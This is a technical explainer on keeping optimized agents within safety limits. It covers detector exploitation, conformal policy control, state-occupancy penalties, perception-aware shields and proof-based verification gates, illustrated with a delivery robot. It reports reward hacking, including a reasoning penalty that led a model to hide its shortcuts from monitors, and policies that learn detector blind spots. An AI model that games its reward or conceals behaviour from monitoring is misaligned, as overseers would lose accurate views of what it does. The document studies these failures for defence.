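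This is weak evidence against exploitation. Over those 720 episodes, the improving planner earned only 0.06 to 0.09 more reward than random planners with similar computing time. That difference could be due to chance, so the improving planner may not have put much more pressure on the barrier. Twelve unflagged violations against five is also consistent with a real doubling. Each episode ended at its first violation, so the robot lost all later reward. The models' training data followed the same rule, so the predicted reward itself favored avoiding hazards. The study covered two simple navigation tasks.

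### A penalty on written reasoning

A training accident reported by Google is closer to a safety constraint because it involved a penalty for unwanted behaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working towards an answer. A shortcut here is a way to score well without doing the task as intended.

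Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that did not contribute to any production model. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of the solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the beginning to 36.4% by the end.

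If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, then every 100 shortcuts at the beginning became 126 by the end, and the silent ones roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to about 46. Anyone who judged the run by its written reasoning would have seen mentions of shortcuts fall by more than half, even though shortcuts became more common.

The delivery robot's log could mislead its operator in the same way. The share of shortcuts that go unmentioned corresponds to the detector's miss rate, and training changed that share even though the penalty stayed the same. A shortcut still earned its reward, so the model could avoid the penalty by taking the shortcut without mentioning it.

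In a comparable run where the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is evidence that the penalty caused the fall in mentions. It doesn't establish that the penalty caused the rise in shortcuts, because training often produces such a rise without a penalty. Google cites the episode to explain why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

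### Which errors training is likely to exploit

The cases differ in ways that an engineer could look for in advance:

| Error | Does one behaviour work on most tasks? | Did the model show it early on? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "python" always accepted | Yes | Yes | Collapse |
| "python" accepted half the time | Only half the time | Yes | Not exploited |
| "python" always accepted, instruction-trained model | Yes | No | Never found |
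| Leaky program tests | No | Yes | Errors stayed at a steady rate |
| Penalty on written reasoning | Yes | Yes | Silent shortcuts more than tripled as a share |

The reward for honest work also matters. For a model that got only a fifth of its sums right, the trigger "python" earned more reward than an honest attempt. Gupta and Joshi likewise note that models that can overwrite their grader do so most readily when honest work earns little. This suggests particular caution when a safety constraint sets a limit that is hard to meet. If the delivery robot can hardly ever finish on time while keeping its distance, unreported close passes may be its easiest source of reward.

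By these standards, an optimizer is still likely to exploit the detector's weakness in shade, but unlikely to exploit the mirror carried across the pavement. A low overall error rate doesn't protect against either, since the checker had accepted few wrong answers before training and "python" still caused a collapse.

These features can rank a detector's errors, but they can't predict the outcome of a single run. Five runs collapsed and five did not, although all ten used the same judge, which accepted empty answers.

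The evidence also comes from a narrow range of systems. Of the 46 reviewed studies that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family. The models rarely had more than 32 billion parameters, and most tasks were mathematical. Several of the main results rest on one random seed, or on one pairing of model and judge. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies in which a checker assessed agents on long tasks, the setting most like the delivery robot's. More capable models might find checker errors that these models missed, or might score well enough by honest work to gain less from exploiting them.

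Some of the relevant features are easy to measure before training. Zhang drew 16 programs per exercise from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the extended ones. Exercises with higher counts tended to be those where training later rewarded more wrong programs (rank correlation 0.80). The operator of the delivery robot could likewise have an observer check a large sample of trips under the reference policy and look for conditions shared by the close passes that the detector missed. This check can find only errors that the robot already encounters. That was enough in Zhang's experiment, because training mostly rewarded mistakes that the untrained model was already making.

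## Limiting how far the agent may move from tested behaviour

Since nobody can reliably predict which errors a training run will exploit, the operator can limit how far training moves the robot from tested behaviour. If no action becomes much more likely than it was in the tests, the test evidence still applies to the new policy.

Engineers often restrict a policy by penalizing its KL divergence from the reference policy. But the weight of the penalty doesn't correspond directly to a rate of harm, so they have to find a suitable value by trial and error. In conformal policy control, which Prinster and colleagues presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, the operator instead chooses the acceptable rate of harm, and the method calculates how much the policy can change without exceeding that rate.

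### One setting, chosen from test data

The method extends conformal risk control, a way to choose a single setting of a system from test data. Suppose an operator wants the detector to miss at most 1% of close passes and has recorded 4,999 of them. Making the detector more sensitive can only reduce the misses. The operator adds one imaginary close pass, assumes that the detector misses it, and chooses the least sensitive setting that keeps the misses within 1% of the 5,000 passes. That setting may miss up to 49 of the recorded passes, since (49 + 1)/5,000 = 1%.

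The imaginary pass represents the next real one. If the next pass comes from the same source as the recordings, the detector has at most a 1% chance of missing it, averaged over all the sets of recordings the operator might have collected.

This argument needs a setting that can only reduce harm as an operator makes it more cautious. Many kinds of harm have no such setting. For example, an operator can't adjust whether a particular close pass breaks the rule. Prinster and colleagues therefore adjust how often the agent takes each action.

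### Capping the change

For the delivery robot, conformal policy control would work as follows:

1. The operator runs a safe policy π₀, and an independent observer records which trips contain a violation.
2. Engineers train an optimized policy π by any method, without using those records.
3. For a threshold β, they cap the probability of each action at β times its probability under the safe policy. The capped policy is proportional to min(π(a|x), β · π₀(a|x)).
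4. They estimate the capped policy's rate of harm by weighting each recorded trip by its likelihood ratio. They also add one imaginary trip that contains a violation and has the largest possible weight.
5. They start with a very small β, which reproduces the safe policy, and raise it until the estimate exceeds the limit. They keep the last value that passed.

The safe policy must already be within the limit. The robot's reference policy doesn't qualify, because it breaks the rule on 1% of trips and the operator allows only 0.1%. Suppose the operator has a slower version that qualifies. In 100,000 trips, it goes through a street market 1,000 times, with 10 violations, and has 9 violations on the other 99,000 trips. The optimized policy goes through the market on half of its trips. The estimates are then:

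| Threshold β | Trips through the market | Estimated violations per 10,000 trips | With the imaginary trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 5.7% | 6.5 | 7.1 |
| 4 | 7.4% | 8.2 | 9.0 |
| 5 | 9.1% | 9.9 | 10.8 |
| No cap | 50% | 50.5 | 55.4 |

The limit is 10 violations in 10,000 trips, so the search over whole numbers fails at 5 and returns 4. Trips through the market become 7.4 times as likely, not four times, because the capped probabilities are then scaled up to sum to 1. The worst-case bound, which multiplies the safe policy's rate of harm by the largest likelihood ratio, would have stopped the search at 2. Reweighting permits more change because it uses information about where the violations happened.

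In service, the robot applies the cap by rejection sampling. The optimized policy proposes a route, and the robot accepts every route that avoids the market. It accepts a market route with a probability of 4 × 0.01/0.5 = 8%, and after a rejection the policy proposes another route. Overall, the robot accepts 54% of proposals, and 0.04/0.54, or 7.4%, of the accepted routes go through the market. This step makes unfamiliar routes rarer without using a detector or judging whether any of them is harmful.

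The Seldonian test in HC-RLHF can only accept or reject a finished policy, whereas this procedure can turn an unsafe policy into one that meets the limit. But if all the time saved comes from cutting through the market, the capped robot keeps only about 13% of the optimized policy's gain over the safe one.

The cap also depends on the amount of data. Even if the observer records no violations, the imaginary trip alone can exceed the limit when its weight is large. With a limit of 1 in 1,000, making an action ten times as likely requires at least 9,990 recorded trips.

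### Why the boldest safe-looking policy is a biased choice

A simpler procedure would estimate the rate of harm for many candidate policies and deploy the boldest one that appears within the limit. Suppose that 20 candidates all exceed the limit slightly, and that each has a 10% chance of an estimate below it. If the errors are independent, the probability that at least one candidate looks safe is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Each estimate may be right on average, but the operator would then deploy a policy whose estimate happened to be too low. Prinster and colleagues relate this to the "optimizer's curse", a known bias in decisions based on the highest estimated value.

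The search reduces the bias by trying policies from most cautious to boldest and stopping at the first failure. A bold policy therefore can't qualify through a lucky estimate if a more cautious one has already failed. The imaginary harmful trip adds a margin that grows as the policy moves further from the tested behaviour.

These precautions don't remove the bias completely. For a related method that adjusts the loss instead of the policy, Prinster and colleagues construct an example with three observations in which the average loss reaches 1.5 times the limit. Their theorem for policies therefore has a correction. If harm is scored from 0 to 1, then

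average harm ≤ α + max(α, 1 − α) · ε,

where ε is the average relative change in β when one recorded trip replaces another. In the market example, β would rise by about 11% if a harmless trip replaced one of the ten market violations, assuming finely spaced thresholds. Under the capped policy, such a violation occurs on fewer than 1 trip in 1,000, so ε is roughly 0.0001. The guarantee is then about 11 violations in 10,000 trips instead of 10. An operator who needs exactly 10 would have to aim slightly lower.

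### Experiments with loose limits

Prinster and colleagues tested their methods on three tasks. In the medical task, a filter removed doubtful claims from a language model's answers, and the limit applied to the share of false claims among those that remained. A stricter filter can raise this share by removing true claims faster than false ones. The researchers tried 20 limits between 0.5% and 10%, with 25 random splits of the data. The average share of false claims stayed within every limit, and the filter kept at least as many true claims as two alternative methods. The policy never changed in this task, so it tested the search from cautious to bold but not the reweighting.

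In the active-learning task, a model chose which records to add to its own training data. The records described a robot arm, the noise of aircraft wings and spending on medical care, and the researchers used an artificial rule to forbid some of them. The model stayed within a 20% limit on all three datasets while its predictions improved. In some cases it predicted better than a model that chose freely.

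In the remaining task, a language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences of 32 symbols, a stand-in for designing proteins. More than 80% of its proposals soon broke the rules for a feasible sequence when there was no control, whereas the rate of infeasible proposals followed the chosen limit once control was added. Limits above 60% produced slightly better sequences than no control, probably because the search wasted fewer evaluations.

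The safety constraint reduced performance only slightly in these tasks because the forbidden choices were often useless as well. A robot that passes too close to someone still delivers its parcel, so its operator should expect a larger drop in performance. The limits of 20% and 60% are hundreds of times looser than 1 in 1,000, and the experiments don't show how much improvement would remain under such a strict limit.

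### When past data shape the next policy

The mathematics behind the method comes from work on prediction. Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, gave a formal definition of feedback covariate shift:

1. Someone collects independent cases from one distribution of inputs and records the outcome of each.
2. Those data determine a new distribution of inputs, for example because a model trained on them proposes new designs.
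3. The next input comes from the new distribution, but the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same.

For the robot, the situation and the chosen route are the input, and harm is the outcome. Fannjiang and colleagues also mention driving systems that act on computer vision, although their experiments concern proteins. For the next case, their method produces a range of outcomes that contains the true outcome with a chosen probability. It weights past cases by likelihood ratios that account for how the data influenced the new distribution. The guarantee holds for any finite number of cases and any prediction model, but it covers only one round of data collection and redesign.

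A robot that keeps learning goes through many rounds, and *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (Prinster, Stanton and colleagues, 2024) proves that the guarantee extends to them. In its most general form, the exact calculation considers every order in which the cases could have arrived, which means 3.6 million orders for just ten cases. The paper therefore approximates the calculation by using only the most recent rounds. In simulated protein design with a neural network, looking back three or four rounds kept the ranges reliable for all ten rounds tested, whereas methods that ignored the repeated feedback became unreliable.

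However, some of these ranges were infinitely wide. An infinite range always contains the true outcome, so the guarantee held but was useless. The 2024 study restored finite ranges by restricting how far the agent could shift its choices. The study describes the conflict this way: "To control is to change, but statistics requires consistency." Conformal policy control extends this approach by calculating the restriction from the operator's limit.

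### Control with high probability

Conformal policy control limits harm on average over the datasets an operator might have collected. Suppose 20 operators each calibrate a robot on their own records. If 19 of the robots never break the rule and the other breaks it on 2% of trips, the average rate is 1 in 1,000 and the guarantee holds, even though people who live near that one robot face the 2% rate.

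In *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026) aim to ensure that the probability of deploying a policy whose rate of harm exceeds the limit is below a chosen δ. Their method estimates the rate of harm for each policy on a finite list, then adds the same safety margin q to every estimate. With probability 1 − δ, q is at least as large as the largest underestimate on the list, so the operator may deploy any policy whose estimate plus q is within the limit, including the one furthest from tested behaviour. If no policy qualifies, the system uses the safe policy.

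To find q, the method multiplies each observation's contribution to the estimation error by a random number drawn from a normal distribution, adds up the results for each policy and records the largest total. It repeats this many times to estimate how large the worst underestimate is likely to be.

The probability of exceeding the limit falls to δ or below as the number of rounds grows. Because this result is only asymptotic, the probability may be higher in early rounds, when a newly deployed robot has the least data. The proof also requires every policy to give every action at least some minimum probability.

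Guo and colleagues tested the method on these tasks:

| Task | Limit on harm | Allowed failure probability δ |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing breast cancer | 4% of cancers missed | 10% |
| Choosing investments | Worst option chosen 10% of the time | 10% |
| Answering safety questions | 10% of given answers wrong | 20% |

The method met its target in all three tasks, but only the diagnosis and investment tasks involved feedback, because the researchers used a fixed series of models for the safety questions. They also repeated the medical-claims task with 1,000 random splits and δ = 20%. The new method kept enough of the splits within the limit, but the less cautious search by Prinster and colleagues did not.

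### Change in the states an agent visits

A limit on how much each action changes can be too weak when actions have lasting effects. Laidlaw and colleagues show this with a simulated diabetes patient. One policy saved money by giving slightly less insulin at each step. Its actions stayed close to those of the original policy, but the patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range. A delivery robot could likewise steer a few centimetres closer to people at each step and end up beside them.

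They therefore compare policies by their occupancy measures, which describe how often each policy visits each state and takes each action there. They call a measured reward a correlated proxy if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward under a base policy. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under the base policy. Their theorem states that

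gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) · (gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) · χ²)).

The formula expresses each gain in standard deviations under the base policy, and χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the occupancy measures. If behaviour changes a lot, the proxy gain must therefore be large to guarantee any real improvement.

The theorem can also be applied to a detector by treating each trip as one step, the absence of a report as the proxy and the absence of a violation as the true reward. With violations on 1% of trips, a 1% miss rate and no false alarms, the correlation r is about 0.995. If training then cuts reports from 99 to 10 in 10,000 trips, the theorem guarantees a fall in violations only when χ² is below about 0.8. Choosing the fastest of 100 routes can produce a χ² of up to 49, so even with a correlation this high on the old trips, the guarantee covers only a modest change in behaviour.

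Laidlaw and colleagues tested penalties on both kinds of change in five environments:

- In traffic control, the proxy was average speed. Without a penalty, automated cars blocked the on-ramps to keep the highway moving.
- In pandemic control, the proxy left out the political cost of restrictions.
- In glucose control, the proxy put the cost of insulin ahead of the patient's health.
- In a chatbot task, a small reward model was the proxy for a larger one.
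- In a small grid world, a robot could stand in a sprinkler, from where all the tomatoes it was supposed to water looked watered.

The table gives the median true reward over five runs for the most successful version and strength of each penalty. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | Penalty on actions | Penalty on states visited | Trained on true reward |
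|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | Same as actions | Not tested |
| Grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Optimizing the proxy without a penalty did worse than the base policy in every environment. Penalizing changes in actions prevented most of the damage but brought almost no improvement in the pandemic and glucose tasks. Penalizing changes in the states visited did better in all four environments where the two penalties differ. The two penalties are the same for the chatbot because it gives a single answer, so its actions don't affect later states.

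Staying close to the base policy limited improvement much more in some tasks than in others. The best state penalty achieved about 86% of the improvement possible from training on the true reward in glucose control, but only 21% in pandemic control. These figures are optimistic, because an operator who can't measure the true reward can't use it to pick the best penalty. The penalty also relies on another trained network, which estimates χ² by learning to tell the two policies' states apart.

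### What the safe policy and its labels must supply

A robot developer may not have a safe policy to start from. Prinster and colleagues point out that any existing policy can serve as the starting point if its harm is within the limit, and that an operator who knows little can set a loose limit. The mathematics is then valid, but a loose limit doesn't help an operator who needs violations on no more than 1 trip in 1,000.

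The safe policy also limits what the robot can ever do. If the safe policy never takes a riverside path, the cap on that path is β times zero, so no amount of data will allow the robot to use it. The operator could have the safe policy try the path occasionally, as long as total harm stays within the limit. Reweighting also requires the operator to know how likely each policy was to take the recorded actions. Language models provide these probabilities, but many robot planners just take the movement with the best score.

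The guarantee assumes that the surroundings stay the same. Prinster and colleagues say that the operator may need to recalibrate if the mix of situations changes, as it would for the robot in winter. A subtler problem is that people may react to the new policy. If pedestrians get used to a robot that stops for them and begin to walk closer to it, a route that was harmless in the records may no longer be harmless.

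The labels must also record actual harm. In the medical experiment, GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the answers and also checked each claim against a reference answer. If it labelled a false claim as supported, the claim counted as true, so the guarantee limits only the claims that it labelled false.

If the detector supplied the labels for the robot, its blind spots would carry over into the guarantee. Suppose shade from the market stalls makes the detector miss 4 of the 10 violations there. The market then looks safer than it is, and the search chooses a β of 7 instead of 4. The estimate, including the imaginary trip, is 9.4 violations in 10,000 trips, but the true rate is about 13, above the limit of 10. If the detector missed all 10 market violations, the search would approve the optimized policy with no cap, and the estimate would be 5.5 violations in 10,000 trips when the true rate was about 50.

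An independent observer would prevent this error and would have to check only the safe policy's trips. The operator could reuse the observer's labels to calibrate other optimized policies, as long as the surroundings stayed the same.

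## Error bounds for every state, and proof in place of detection

Capping how much a policy can change keeps old test results valid, but it also limits how much training can improve the policy. The operator does not need a cap if the detector's miss rate has a bound that holds in every state the robot can reach.

Let m(s) be the probability that the detector misses a violation that happens in state s. A state here includes everything that affects detection, such as the light, the person's clothes and the robot's angle. The average miss rate is

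Σ w(s) · m(s),

where w(s) is the share of violations that happen in state s. The detector determines m, but the policy determines w, which is how training can raise the average by moving violations into low sun. If m(s) ≤ ε in every state, the average is at most ε under any policy, because an average cannot exceed its largest term.

Such a bound also means that a limit on reports limits harm. Wherever violations happen, the detector reports at least a share 1 − ε of them. If it reports violations on at most a share α of trips, then

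share of trips with harm ≤ α / (1 − ε).

Suppose low sun is the worst state and the detector misses 40% of violations there. If it reports violations on at most 10 trips in 10,000, then violations happen on at most 10/0.6, or about 17. An operator who holds reports to 6 in 10,000 keeps violations within the original limit of 10, however strongly training favours low sun. A mediocre detector can therefore be good enough if it catches a reasonable share of violations in every state. But if it misses every violation beside a mirrored shopfront, then ε = 1 and there is no bound, however rare such shopfronts are.

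### Calibrating for every position in a room

In *Perceive With Confidence*, Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024) built a bound of this kind for a walking robot that has to avoid furniture. A trained model draws boxes around the obstacles, and a planner keeps the robot out of the boxes. An error rate averaged over one planner's paths would not stay valid, because correcting the boxes changes the paths, and the robot then sees the furniture from new angles. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same problem for groups of agents, where updating the safety margins changes the control policies and may invalidate the margins' guarantee.

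Dixit and colleagues collect a few hundred rooms where the furniture's location is known. For each room, they find the smallest enlargement of the boxes that covers all the furniture from every position. They then choose an enlargement that, with 99% confidence, should be large enough in all but a fraction ε of new rooms. In any room where it is large enough, the boxes cover all the furniture whichever path the robot takes.

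In 100 new simulated rooms with chairs, the rate of missed obstacles stayed below every limit tested. A version calibrated on the average over positions exceeded its limit every time.

Nobody can check every position, so in practice people check a fixed sample of positions, and a planner can be restricted to those. The guarantee is still an average over rooms. An average is enough for a robot that someone places in a room, but a delivery robot chooses its own streets, and training could lead it to choose streets where the enlargement is too small.

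### What a shield needs to know

A shield is a component that blocks actions that could lead to an unsafe state. Engineers compute it from a model of how the machine moves. For an aircraft following the centreline of a taxiway, the shield lists the permitted turns for each position and heading. Unlike a simple filter, it also blocks a turn that is harmless now but leaves no safe way to continue.

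*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) proves a guarantee for a shield that always knows the true state. The shield permits an action only if the probability of reaching an unsafe state within a set number of steps is at most λ when the aircraft continues in the safest way. If the aircraft starts in a safe state and always has a permitted action, the probability that it reaches an unsafe state within n steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ.

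A learned detector breaks this guarantee when it supplies the wrong state. Suppose the aircraft is to the right of the centreline and the detector places it to the left. The shield then permits a right turn. Its calculation is still correct for the reported position, but from its actual position the aircraft may leave the taxiway.

The remedy in the 2025 paper is conformal prediction, which makes the network output a set of states with, say, a 99% chance of containing the true one. The "conformal shield" permits only actions that are safe in every state in the set.

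But the 99% is an average over the calibration images. Scarbro and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established the guarantee they wanted for each permitted action, because the calibration images come from an unshielded agent that acts at random, and a shielded agent visits other states. They suggest repeating the calibration with images from the shielded agent, but leave this to future work.

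### Intervals for each kind of misperception

*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) replaces the average with a separate bound for each state. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) models a system whose controller receives only uncertain observations of the true state. In an interval POMDP, the probability of each observation is known only to lie within a range.

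To find the ranges, testers count how often the network gives each output in each true state. Suppose they have 3,000 images with a person close to the robot, and the network labels 30 of them "clear". The Clopper–Pearson method, an exact way to calculate confidence intervals for proportions, gives a range of about 0.7% to 1.4% for this error rate at 95% confidence. With 16 states and 16 outputs there are 256 ranges, and each has to be wider for all of them to be right at once with 95% confidence. The range in this example becomes about 0.5% to 1.9%. These ranges do not depend on how often a policy visits each state.

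While the system runs, the shield tracks beliefs, which are the probabilities of the possible states given all actions and observations so far. Since the observation probabilities are ranges, many beliefs are consistent with the same history. The exact set of beliefs soon becomes too complicated to compute, so the shield keeps a simpler set that contains it. It permits an action only if, under every belief in that set, the probability that a shield with perfect perception would permit it is at least b.

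Scarbro and Mangal give a numerical example with two states, which here can stand for a clear path and a person in the way. Before the next image, the probability that the path is clear lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The network outputs "clear" for 70% to 90% of images of a clear path and for 20% to 40% of images with a person. It now outputs "clear". The lowest probability consistent with all this is

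(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 0.54,

and the highest is about 0.87. If driving on is safe only when the path is clear, the shield permits it for b = 0.5 and blocks it for b = 0.6.

The theorem covers a run of n steps. Let g be the lowest probability that an action permitted under perfect perception keeps the system within its safe set of states. With confidence λ over the test data, the system stays in the safe set throughout with probability at least

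(b · g)ⁿ.

The same bound holds even if the controller chooses the most dangerous permitted action at every step, so it covers a policy optimized for speed. Training can change the policy by any amount. However, the bound requires the system to start in the safe set, have a finite number of states and move exactly as the model describes. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) warns that a shielded agent may violate its specification if the model's structure differs from the real system's.

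### Four case studies

Scarbro and Mangal compared shields on four simulated tasks. In TaxiNet an aircraft follows a centreline, in Obstacle a robot crosses a grid, in CartPole a cart balances a pole, and in Refuel a vehicle has to avoid obstacles without running out of fuel. The perception errors came from trained networks in TaxiNet and CartPole and were artificial in the other two.

The table compares their shield with a simpler one that tracks a single belief and treats the measured error rates as exact. A run is "stuck" if the shield blocks every action. Each result comes from 200 runs at the threshold b that gave the fewest failures.

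| Task | States | Possible observations | Single belief: failed / stuck | All consistent beliefs: failed / stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet | 16 | 16 | 35.5% / 15.5% | 25.5% / 21.5% |
| Obstacle | 50 | 3 | 16% / 52.5% | 5.5% / 80.5% |
| CartPole | 82 | 82 | 1.5% / 0% | Too slow to run |
| Refuel | 344 | 29 | 0% / 84% | Too slow to run |

Allowing for all consistent beliefs reduced failures where it was feasible, but left the robot stuck in most Obstacle runs. The advantage in TaxiNet is also uncertain. In further runs with intervals of different widths and unfavourable perception errors, the lowest failure rates were 27% for the new shield and 29.5% for the single belief. The new shield got stuck in 19.5% of runs, compared with only 0.5% for the single belief.

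In another TaxiNet experiment, the conformal shield failed in 12.5% of runs at its most cautious setting, compared with 32% for the interval shield. But it got stuck in 85.5% of runs, compared with 46% for the interval shield, and finished only 2% safely. At a less cautious setting, it never got stuck but failed in 75% of runs. The conformal shield uses each image without the history, which is probably why it either blocks nearly everything or permits too much. The experiment assumed that the conformal calibration still held, so it did not test how a policy change affects it.

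None of these tasks tested a controller that had learned to exploit the shield. Scarbro and Mangal trained the controllers without it and rewarded them for avoiding failure. They searched the measured ranges for the perception errors that made the controller fail most often, but the controller did not adapt to those errors.

### Small errors over many steps

Even at the strictest threshold, b = 0.95, the theorem gives only a weak safety guarantee over a whole run. All four tasks have g = 1, so the guaranteed probability of staying safe for TaxiNet's 20 steps is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. In the simulations, the aircraft avoided failure in 66% to 73% of runs. For Obstacle, the guarantee is 28% over 25 steps, and the robot avoided failure in 92% to 94% of runs.

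The same accumulation affects a detector with a much lower error rate. Suppose the probability of a miss is at most 0.1% at each step, whatever happened before. The probability of at least one miss in 50 steps can then be as high as

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9%.

The bound holds even if the steps are dependent, because each factor already accounts for everything that came before. If a single miss can cause a violation, an operator who wants at most 1 missed violation in 10,000 trips of 50 steps needs a bound of about 2 in a million per step. Demonstrating that bound with 95% confidence requires, for each state, roughly 1.5 million harmful cases without a miss.

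The calculated probability of harm is much lower if harm requires several misses in a row. With a miss rate of 7% per image, five successive misses are very unlikely only if the errors are independent. A 7% bound that holds whatever came before removes the need for that assumption, but the detector must then meet the bound even after missing the same person four times in a row, which it probably doesn't if the person is wearing a dark coat against a dark hedge.

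### When cases in one state are not alike

Scarbro and Mangal's intervals remain valid when a new policy changes how often the system visits each state, but not necessarily when the error probabilities within a state change. These two kinds of change are separate only if each state contains everything that affects the detector's errors. Real models group many different cases into one state, and a new policy can change the mix of those cases and therefore the state's error probabilities.

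CartPole divides the angle of the pole into three bins of about 10 degrees each. A network that estimates the bin will probably make most of its mistakes near a boundary. If the test data cover the bin evenly, the measured error rate averages these cases with easier ones in the middle. The error rate is then much higher under a controller that keeps the pole near a boundary, even if the pole never leaves the bin.

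Suppose one of the delivery robot's states covers all close passes in shade. The detector misses 1% of these passes because 1% of the people there wear dark coats and it misses all of them. The interval for this miss rate might run from 0.5% to 1.9%, which is correct for the people in the tests. But if the robot learns to pass closely only when it sees a dark coat, the true miss rate in the same state becomes 100%.

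Repeated observations make the problem worse. In the two-state example, each further image reported as "clear" multiplies the lowest odds of a clear path by 0.7/0.4, or 1.75. After ten of these images, the shield calculates a probability of at least 99.4% that the path is clear. If a dark coat causes all ten errors, the ten images contain little more information than one, but the shield will still let the robot drive at the person.

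*Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) addresses this problem in predicting how other agents will move. It calculates a separate error bound for each region of a grid. A new policy can shift the errors even within a region, so the method adds a margin for that shift and gives a way to calculate the grid resolution needed for a given tolerance.

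A finer grid needs more data and computation. The CartPole grid divides each of four quantities into three bins, which makes 81 states plus one for failure. Six bins each would make 1,297 states, and the shield was already too slow with 82. Even a finer grid over position and speed would not separate dark coats from light ones. To find such differences, testers can search each state for its worst cases instead of sampling it at random. The operator can then use the highest miss rate they find, though testers may overlook a case that the robot later encounters.

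### Scrivens's case for proof

If every detector has errors that a policy may find, an operator might prefer a gate that accepts only what it can prove safe. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, argues for such a gate in systems that repeatedly propose changes to their own parameters. The gate accepts or rejects each change.

Let fₙ be the probability that the gate accepts an unsafe change at step n, and uₙ the probability that it accepts a safe one. Scrivens requires the sum of all fₙ to be finite, so that total risk stays bounded, and the sum of all uₙ to be infinite, so that improvement never stops. According to the theorem, no classifier can meet both requirements if fₙ falls at least as fast as c/nᵖ for some p > 1 and the safe and unsafe changes overlap enough.

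The proof uses likelihood ratios, as the bounds on changes in policy do. A classifier accepts some region of possible changes. Wherever safe changes are common in that region, overlap means that there are some unsafe ones too. Hölder's inequality, a standard bound on the average of a product, turns this into

uₙ ≤ C · fₙᵏ,

where C and k depend on the two distributions and k lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the gate scores each change, and the scores of safe and unsafe changes follow bell curves one standard deviation apart. Then C is about 2.72 and k can be 2/3. If the gate becomes stricter over time so that fₙ = 1/n², then uₙ is at most 2.72/n^(4/3). These values add up to less than 10, however long the system runs.

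Scrivens also calculates the best possible result for a finite run. Suppose the fₙ may add up to 1 over a million steps, or one in a million per step. With the same bell curves, the best classifier accepts about 87 safe changes in a million. A proof-based gate never accepts an unsafe change. Scrivens assumes that it can prove half of the safe changes are safe, and so credits it with about 500,000 accepted changes.

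The proof-based gate starts from a controller already shown to stay at least a distance m from any obstacle. If changing the parameters by one unit shifts the path by at most L, then any change smaller than the radius m/L is safe. The gate measures the change and accepts it if it is below this radius. After using up the radius, the system can verify its new controller and start again from there.

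### Eighteen classifiers and an easier test

*Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026) tested 18 classifiers on a simulated controller with 240 parameters that steers a point around three circular obstacles. All 18 failed the requirements. A fixed network accepted 37% of unsafe changes and 42% of safe ones, which is little better than chance. A network retrained every 50 steps rejected everything after step 42. The proof-based gate accepted all 500 changes in a separate test, and none was unsafe.

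But the gates were tested on changes of different sizes. The classifiers were tested on random changes with a standard deviation of 0.01 per parameter, of which only about 19% were safe. The proof-based gate was tested on changes with a standard deviation of 0.00033, about 30 times smaller. All 500 of these changes were safe and the gate accepted them all, so a gate that accepted everything would have had the same perfect score. When Scrivens tested the proof-based gate on changes of the larger size, it accepted none.

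The classifiers also had to judge a controller from its parameters, or from summaries such as their average and spread, without seeing it drive. Other gates in the study ran the changed controller in the simulator. One of them, with full access to the simulated safety check, accepted 78 safe changes and no unsafe ones. Scrivens notes that such a gate in effect runs the check itself, which takes far more computation than measuring the size of a change. An operator who can run those simulations need not give up testing because the 18 classifiers failed.

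The larger experiments relied on estimates of L. In one of five runs with a simulated arm and physical obstacles, the gate accepted 6 unsafe changes out of 400. Scrivens also applied the method to fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B, a 7.6-billion-parameter language model, and defined safety by the model's answers to test prompts. Every check passed with 10 prompts, but in a run with 50 prompts, 20 of 49 checks failed and so did the final model.

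An optimizer can exploit an estimated L just as it can exploit a detector. Scrivens estimated L partly from random changes to the parameters and multiplied the result by a safety factor, but an optimizer may move the parameters in a direction to which the system is unusually sensitive. Scrivens did not test adversarial changes and lists this as a limitation. For controllers of up to 17,408 parameters, Scrivens also calculated L mathematically, which removes this weakness but shrinks the permitted radius to 0.00003 for the largest controller.

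### How far the theorem reaches

Scrivens acknowledges that the inequality is standard, and presents the requirements for an endless run of changes as the new contribution. Any gate with a constant error rate, however small, fails the first requirement, because a constant added up forever is infinite. A developer who plans 100 updates, however, needs only an acceptable total risk over those 100. Scrivens also states an exception for endless runs. If fₙ falls as slowly as 1/(n ln²n), total risk is still finite, and the best classifier may go on accepting safe changes indefinitely.

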